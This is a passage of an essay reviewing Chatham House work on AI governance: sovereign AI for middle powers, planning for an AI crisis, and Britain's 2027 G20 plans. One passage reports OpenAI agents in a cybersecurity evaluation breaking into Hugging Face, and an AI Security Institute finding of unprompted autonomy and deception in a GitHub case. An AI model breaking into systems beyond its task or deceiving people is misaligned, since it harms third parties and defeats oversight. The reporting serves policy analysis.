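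I find this a convincing case against a grand new agency, but a less convincing one for the alternative. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter were working with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed. Better coordination would not give the others a reason to start. Later events fit the diagnosis rather well, since the new global institution that did appear was part of the rivalry it would need to overcome. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, as the Washington think tank Brookings reported in *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

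The institute's contributors were lukewarm about most of the official efforts of these years. Roberts and colleagues credited the G7's Hiroshima process, begun in 2023, with drawing on the work of other bodies, but noted that G7 members agreed only on general rules because they disagreed about what kind to write. The UN's Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024, was closer to their approach than to a CERN for AI, since it called for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. The essayists disagreed about the EU AI Act. Krasodomski and colleagues observed in their summary that it has no legal force outside the EU and is at odds with American and Chinese practice. Tarkowski welcomed its exemptions for open-source developers, but Gwagwa thought it paternalistic because African countries might have to follow European rules to sell to Europe.

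### Sovereign AI

By 2026 the institute's technology team had turned to what a country can do for itself if global rules are weak and two countries dominate AI. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) argue for sovereign AI, which they define as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. Their advice is for middle powers, meaning countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still want some influence over AI.

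They compared the published strategies of 16 such countries and the EU, chosen for their differing AI capacity and some prospect of regional cooperation. They also held workshops and informal, anonymous interviews with people building sovereign AI in Europe and Southeast Asia. These methods are a reasonable way to find out what governments want but a weaker way to find out what works, because strategies are statements of intent and people who build sovereign AI for a living are likely to believe in it.

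Governments gave reasons ranging from economic growth to protecting local languages. One of the more concrete reasons was the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. The act affects nearly everyone because three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate cloud computing. CNAS, another Washington think tank, also attributed much of the interest in sovereign AI to unease about American policy (CNAS 2026).

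The Chatham House paper divides what a country needs for AI into technical foundations, such as chips and data, and supporting conditions, such as energy, talent and public trust. Middle powers depend on the two leading countries for nearly all of the technical foundations because of the sums of money involved.

| Country or project | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $109.1 billion | Private AI investment in 2024 |
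| China | $9.3 billion | Private AI investment in 2024 |
| United Kingdom | $4.5 billion | Private AI investment in 2024 |
| Stargate, United States | $500 billion | Planned AI infrastructure |
| United Arab Emirates | $200 billion | Commitment to AI infrastructure |
| South Korea | $75 billion | Sovereign AI investment announced in 2025 |
| EU "AI Factories" | €20 billion | Shared computing infrastructure |
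| India | $1.25 billion | Sovereign AI strategy |

Only the first three rows are directly comparable, because the others are promises over different periods. The gap has also grown. Brookings puts private investment in 2025 at almost $286 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Varela Sandoval and colleagues think energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient, because data centres need cheap power and, ideally, a cool climate.

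They conclude that full independence is impossible for middle powers, and describe four ways to get some control without it.

A country can **specialise** in something others cannot do without, as the Netherlands does with ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Varela Sandoval and colleagues advise governments to pick one or two such niches and to take powers to block foreign takeovers. They regard Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014 as a major strategic loss. But a government must guess years ahead which niche will matter, and even a successful company can be vulnerable, since American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

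It can **align** with a superpower. The Emirates used their money and cheap energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, and got access to advanced American models in return. This is the fastest path, but it leaves a country exposed if its patron's priorities change. In June 2026 an American order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings recounts. The paper had recommended written guarantees of access four months earlier, but it is doubtful whether a guarantee would survive an order of that kind. (A CERN for AI would have had the same problem, since most of its staff would be foreign nationals.)

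It can **share** the costs with its peers. EU members pool money for supercomputers and research and bargain as one market, but they also argue about who hosts the computers and who pays. The EU still depends on American cloud companies. In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven very large AI data centres. Five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion that year, much of it on AI. In June 2026 Orange Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* a Chinese expert's view that European technological sovereignty might be an "illusion" and that Beijing should make its products indispensable to middle powers.

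Finally, a country can **hedge** by using several suppliers and building its own systems where independence matters most. Japan buys American chips and cloud services but pays for Japanese-language models for government use. Hedging takes a lot of technical skill, because the country has to make rival systems work together and be able to move its data between them. It may also overlook a dependency in the underlying technology. Japan's new Noetra project, which is building models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still interfere with it.

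Open models help most with hedging, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer's home country decides. Tarkowski had defended openness as a check on companies, but it also offers protection against foreign governments. However, the developer may stop releasing new versions, and the government still needs a supplier for the chips.

The four paths are a useful list of options, and Varela Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that none gives full sovereignty. However, they define sovereign AI so broadly that a country counts as pursuing it even if it runs its public services on another country's models, on terms the other country can change, so long as it chose this deliberately. "Informed dependence", their own phrase for good alignment, seems to me a more accurate name for this arrangement.

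### Why the race might become multipolar

Katja Bego of the International Security Programme is more hopeful about the smaller countries' chances, though not about the world they would be competing in. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure...* (2026), she describes four trends that could loosen the American and Chinese hold on AI:

- Governments and investors are putting more money into military AI and "dual-use" AI, which has both civilian and military uses.
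- AI companies are working more closely with their own governments and armed forces, which she calls "patriotic tech".
- Governments want to depend less on foreign technology.
- Investors increasingly doubt that spending on frontier models will pay off.

Her argument rests mainly on the first trend. Young technology companies in Europe often move to America because they cannot raise enough money at home. An army that buys their products gives them income and a reason to stay. Engineers and investors gather around them, and some of what they learn has civilian uses. Silicon Valley developed in much this way through Cold War defence contracts, and Bego thinks Israel, South Korea and Ukraine show that smaller countries can do something similar. The EU spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what it spent a decade earlier, and by some estimates venture investment in its dual-use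 AI companies rose by around 80 per cent in a year.

The second trend answers Missy Cummings's 2017 question of whether armed forces would end up leasing AI from technology companies. By 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had agreements with the Pentagon. Bego expects such ties to make other countries more suspicious of American products and so strengthen the third trend. In early 2026 a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use of the company's models showed that such agreements are also risky for companies.

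The fourth trend matters because she sees AI as three races: to build the most advanced models, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it. If investors lost patience with the first race, money and attention might shift to cheaper open models and to the other two races, where China and smaller countries are better placed.

Bego rightly calls her conclusions speculative, and there are reasons to doubt that all this adds up to a multipolar race. Extra defence spending helps smaller countries catch up only if the leaders do not increase theirs as effectively, and American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of European NATO members combined. Frontier spending had not fallen as expected by September 2026. Bego puts spending by the largest American companies at over $300 billion in 2025, and Brookings expected five of them to spend well over twice that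 in 2026. She also assumes fairly steady technical progress and leaves artificial general intelligence out of her analysis, although a large jump at the frontier is what would most likely undermine it.

Bego expects that a multipolar market would be more fragmented and less stable, with rival blocs building incompatible systems, and she advises companies to rehearse being cut off from a market or supplier at short notice. The market might also be less multipolar than it looked, since a country could spread and apply AI successfully while still relying on American or Chinese models.

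## Planning for an AI crisis, 2026

New institutions and sovereign AI may both fail to give most countries much control over AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026) argues that it will probably take a crisis for governments to accept binding rules, and sets out a plan for making good use of one.

They consider several kinds of crisis. Criminals might use AI to make a biological weapon. Autonomous weapons might misidentify a target and start a conflict. The main AI providers might all fail at once, causing banks and hospitals to fail too. People might lose control of a very capable system. Any of these could be what political scientists call a focusing event, a rare, highly visible shock that draws attention to a problem and weakens resistance to new policy.

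### Four barriers to agreement

The most obvious barrier is the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it gains little from one that binds them, and at present it prefers to shield them from regulation. China will not let outsiders inspect its models' weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does), which makes it hard to check whether China is keeping a promise. Both governments also hope that artificial general intelligence will give them an advantage no rival could match. Middle powers are little help, because they worry more about getting access to AI than about restraining it.

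International institutions are too weak to overrule any of these governments. The UN works by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the most reluctant member will accept. Few countries have copied the EU's AI Act.

Governments also have far less money and expertise than the companies they would regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, £100 million for its first two years, and the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. Regulators depend mostly on information that developers volunteer.

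The last barrier is disagreement about facts. Trust in governments, the media and scientific institutions has fallen, and companies run most of the tests on their own models. If two governments cannot agree on whether a model is dangerous, they are unlikely to agree on whether someone has broken a rule about it. This is the vaguest of the four barriers, since much of the evidence concerns trust in general, but the rest of the argument depends heavily on it.

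### Three earlier crises

The evidence that a crisis could lower these barriers comes from interviews with crisis experts in 2025 and from three case studies.

| Crisis | Scale | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value | The Financial Stability Board, the Basel III rules on bank capital and the Dodd-Frank Act in the US |
| WannaCry cyberattack, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and about $8 billion in losses | A stronger central response to cyberattacks in Britain, but little internationally |
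| COVID-19 | More than 7 million recorded deaths, and an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths | A Pandemic Agreement whose key parts are missing or not binding |

In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff, powers and contacts they needed, and they understood how losses spread between banks, so they could act quickly. The lasting reforms built on existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, replaced an earlier forum, and the G20 became the main place where large economies dealt with each other. Regulators now score the biggest banks on their importance to the financial system, and a bank that passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

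Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments should build institutions before a crisis, because a crisis mostly gives more power to those that already exist. They also cite the 2008 financial crisis as a warning, because poorer countries had little say in the new rules that followed but had to live with them.

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It hit about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million, even though Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. An independent researcher stopped it by buying a web domain. Private firms and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre managed the response, largely through informal contacts. The response showed that experts can coordinate quickly in a narrow, technical crisis without waiting for politicians to negotiate.

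COVID-19 did far more damage and led to much less cooperation. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not stop them. Many people distrusted the experts. The paper calls this "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid".

On this account, the crisis most likely to produce lasting rules has a clear cause and harms all the major powers about equally. It happens in a field where people trust the experts and where institutions already coordinate across borders. A worldwide failure of payment systems would fit this description well, while a pathogen that someone may or may not have designed with AI would fit it badly, although it could kill far more people.

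### What to prepare

Much of the advice follows from the lack of time to negotiate from scratch in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties now and keep them ready. The main obligations and definitions would be fixed, but the text would come in modules, so negotiators could pick the parts that suited the crisis, such as a financial crash or a weapons accident. Governments could decide how to enforce the treaty and share its costs when they adopted it.

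The paper's model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a draft years before enough governments were willing to agree. The amendment is a good example of the value of a draft, but it doesn't fit the paper's larger claim well, because no sudden disaster forced governments to sign it.

The drafts would include **red lines**, risks that governments agree in advance are unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger an agreed procedure, such as an alert to other governments when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. Governments would have to cooperate to agree on the lines, and the same rivalries could prevent that.

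The paper proposes giving AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with the leading companies, so their staff could form cross-border response teams. The paper presents this as more realistic for now than a "CERN for AI". It suggests starting with allies who already share intelligence, which would be quicker but would leave out China.

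Developers would build two kinds of shutdown tool into their systems. A circuit breaker interrupts a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, such as the solution to a problem holding up a chemical attack. A kill switch stops or pauses the whole system.

These tools work best on models that a company runs on its own computers, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. Kill switches can also worry a country that depends on foreign technology. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes anxiety in Westminster about "kill switches" in the American technology on which British forces rely. Isabella Wilkinson is an author of both that piece and the March paper. The two positions are compatible only if governments settle who controls the kill switches, a question the March paper leaves open.

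The paper also recommends back-channels, which are private lines of communication between officials of rival states, like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. UN meetings are too slow for an emergency, though they can give diplomats a common vocabulary beforehand.

### How well the argument holds up

Three cases are too few to establish when crises lead to good rules. Wilkinson and colleagues chose them to show different kinds of response, and say that the chapter is not a comprehensive audit. They then drew the conditions for success from the same cases those conditions are supposed to explain.

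Only the financial crisis clearly produced strong international mechanisms, and even that case is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. The paper says all major economies faced banking failures at once, which gave them the same reasons to cooperate. But China joined the reforms without having a banking crisis, although its exports fell sharply, so perhaps countries can cooperate without suffering such equal harm. The paper also credits WannaCry with clarifying what states may not do in cyberspace, but a footnote dates the UN's norms to 2015, two years before the attack.

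Of the two more successful cases, the financial crisis suggests that comprehensive rules are most likely after a broad shock to every major power, while WannaCry suggests that a narrow shock is easier to manage. Both may be true, in which case the crises that governments handle best may be too small to change much.

COVID-19 is the strongest evidence against the paper's thesis, followed closely by climate change. Both caused enormous harm, yet neither led governments to do enough. The paper responds that a crisis does not guarantee cooperation, and that these failures show why preparation matters. That is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because whether or not cooperation follows a disaster, the outcome can be attributed to the conditions at the time.

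Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have emergency powers to demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations once certain conditions are met. A government could exaggerate a crisis to use these powers, or keep them long afterwards. To guard against this, they say the powers should be transparent and subject to judicial limits and democratic scrutiny. They do not say who would decide that the emergency was over, a point on which such safeguards often fail.

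Another objection is that planning around a crisis means giving up on preventing one. The authors deny that crises are desirable and call their approach "explicitly second-best", since it would be better for governments to agree beforehand. Much of what they propose, such as better information from companies and more capable safety institutes, would also help prevent crises. The best defence of the paper is that these measures would be worth having even if its theory about crises turned out to be wrong.

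The plan needs a shock big enough to change politics but small enough to leave governments able to respond, so it does not help with a crisis from which nobody recovers. Loss of control might be too severe for governments to respond. The paper lists it among the possible triggers and takes no side between people who fear for humanity's survival and people with more modest worries. That keeps the argument open to both groups, but those who take extinction seriously have much less reason to accept a second-best plan.

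### The shocks of 2026

The first test came within weeks, in April, when Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at hacking. According to Chatham House's expert comment *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (3 June 2026), the company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems first.

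Most governments had no access to the model, but Britain's AI Security Institute did, and it published an evaluation of the model's performance in simulated attacks. Anthropic also offered access to the EU and reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board. This fits the March paper rather well, since bodies that already had expertise or authority were involved early.

The comment describes the reaction to Mythos as a rare opening for middle powers, which could either align with a superpower or coordinate with each other. Alignment (one of the four paths in the sovereign AI paper) might bring protection, but would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Later that month, the American order that led Anthropic to suspend two newer models proved the point. The comment favours coordination:

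- The network of AI safety institutes would share information about threats and support response teams.
- Countries would negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, using the companies' interest in stability and in their customers' trust.
- Switzerland, Singapore or Britain would host back-channels, in case talks between the United States and China stalled.

A more alarming incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". In a separate case involving users of GitHub, a code-storage site, Britain's AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear "this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world" (Fortune,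 2026). In the same article, Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, describes the "shell game" that follows such incidents, in which the designer, the deployer and the customer can each say that responsibility is unclear.

By the March paper's standards, the Hugging Face break-in was unlikely to change the world. Its cause was fairly clear, but it did not harm the major powers equally, and no international body had the job of responding. The most direct consequence was domestic. California sued OpenAI in November, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

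In May 2026, at a summit in Beijing, the United States and China announced that they would reopen a dialogue on AI safety that had been paused since 2024. The July break-in came later, so it cannot have caused this. The release of Mythos a month before the announcement might have contributed, but the only evidence is the timing, and the two governments had other reasons to hold a summit.

What happened in July could have influenced the United States' announcement in September of a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, which Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel is very close to what Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended. It gives the two countries a way to talk about a crisis, but neither has accepted binding limits on its AI. Wilkinson and colleagues doubted such limits, and their doubt has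 held up so far this year. They were less accurate in calling AI "a peripheral concern to decision-makers". They expected this to change within two years, but it took only a few months.

### Is AI getting out of control?

The institute's 2018 report described human-level AI as probably decades or centuries away. By September 2026, the institute's researchers were discussing whether AI might kill everyone. Early that month, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

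In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) wrote that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Both dangers are real, though neither affects whether the warning is true. Strict rules can protect companies already large enough to comply with them, and a government that fears a dangerous technology may decide it must develop it before its rival does.

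A writer for UnHerd (2026) was more dismissive and thought extinction unlikely because humanity had survived plagues, volcanoes and ice ages. This is weak reassurance, because a superintelligent AI, unlike those threats, could plan. The same article describes a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had just introduced.

The institute's own output that month covered many of the same topics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Fears*, an episode of her podcast, Maddox (2026) asked experts whether it was time to slow down. For *We are at a moment of peril with AI*, in the autumn issue of *The World Today*, Higgins (2026) interviewed Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book on Google DeepMind. Mallaby wanted regulation urgently and thought Europe would have to follow America's lead. For *How AI could change the world*, in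 the same issue, Chatham House (2026) asked six experts whether other countries should even try to compete with the United States and China.

### Britain and the 2027 G20

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and several of the institute's authors saw this as a chance to act on AI. Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026. In *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, published on 27 August, Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026) advised him to work with other middle powers. They wanted this agenda, including the governance of AI, to be a "pre-eminent" goal of foreign policy and to shape the G20 summit.

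Maddox and colleagues thought Britain could contribute because its AI Security Institute was gaining influence over how governments discuss AI threats. They also expected friction with the United States. A technology deal between the two countries, announced in September 2025, was "essentially frozen" because Washington objected to Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. They advised the British government to be ready to diverge from the United States on digital regulation, and to keep talking to China about AI despite the risk of spying.

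The paper is vague about what an AI agreement should contain. Its closing recommendations include "a clear line on digital policy" and closer work with the EU on digital governance, but none deals with international rules for AI. The paper also advises the government to stop trying to do too much, yet gives it a long list of priorities.

In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. The record of such cooperation is mixed. By September, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. Brookings noted that Japan and South Korea joined despite their growing distrust of the United States, and concluded that countries fall back on an American framework when they have not built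 their own.

In September Burnham announced a British partnership with the United States on military AI, a month after signing one with Ukraine that gives British forces battlefield data to train their systems. Cole and Wilkinson warned that rapid investment could make Britain less secure unless the government required testing and was open about how it used the technology. Tinline (2026) was more hopeful in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that Britain could develop its own capabilities without giving up its autonomy or the American alliance.

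On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that he wanted a G20 deal in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported him saying there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. The AI Security Institute said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham also said self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months".

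Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Krasodomski agreed in December, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), that Britain could use its presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but wrote that it needed the support of the United States and China.

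Krasodomski also co-wrote the March paper, which says that better-designed summits cannot overcome the rivalry between those two countries. The positions are easier to reconcile if the shocks of 2026 have already weakened some of the resistance, or if the compact is partly a draft for later. The G20 is at least a sensible place to try, since both countries are members and it has managed a crisis before. But it works by consensus, so either country could reduce the compact to a statement of principles. Governments could still strengthen that text after a worse incident, if they had time.
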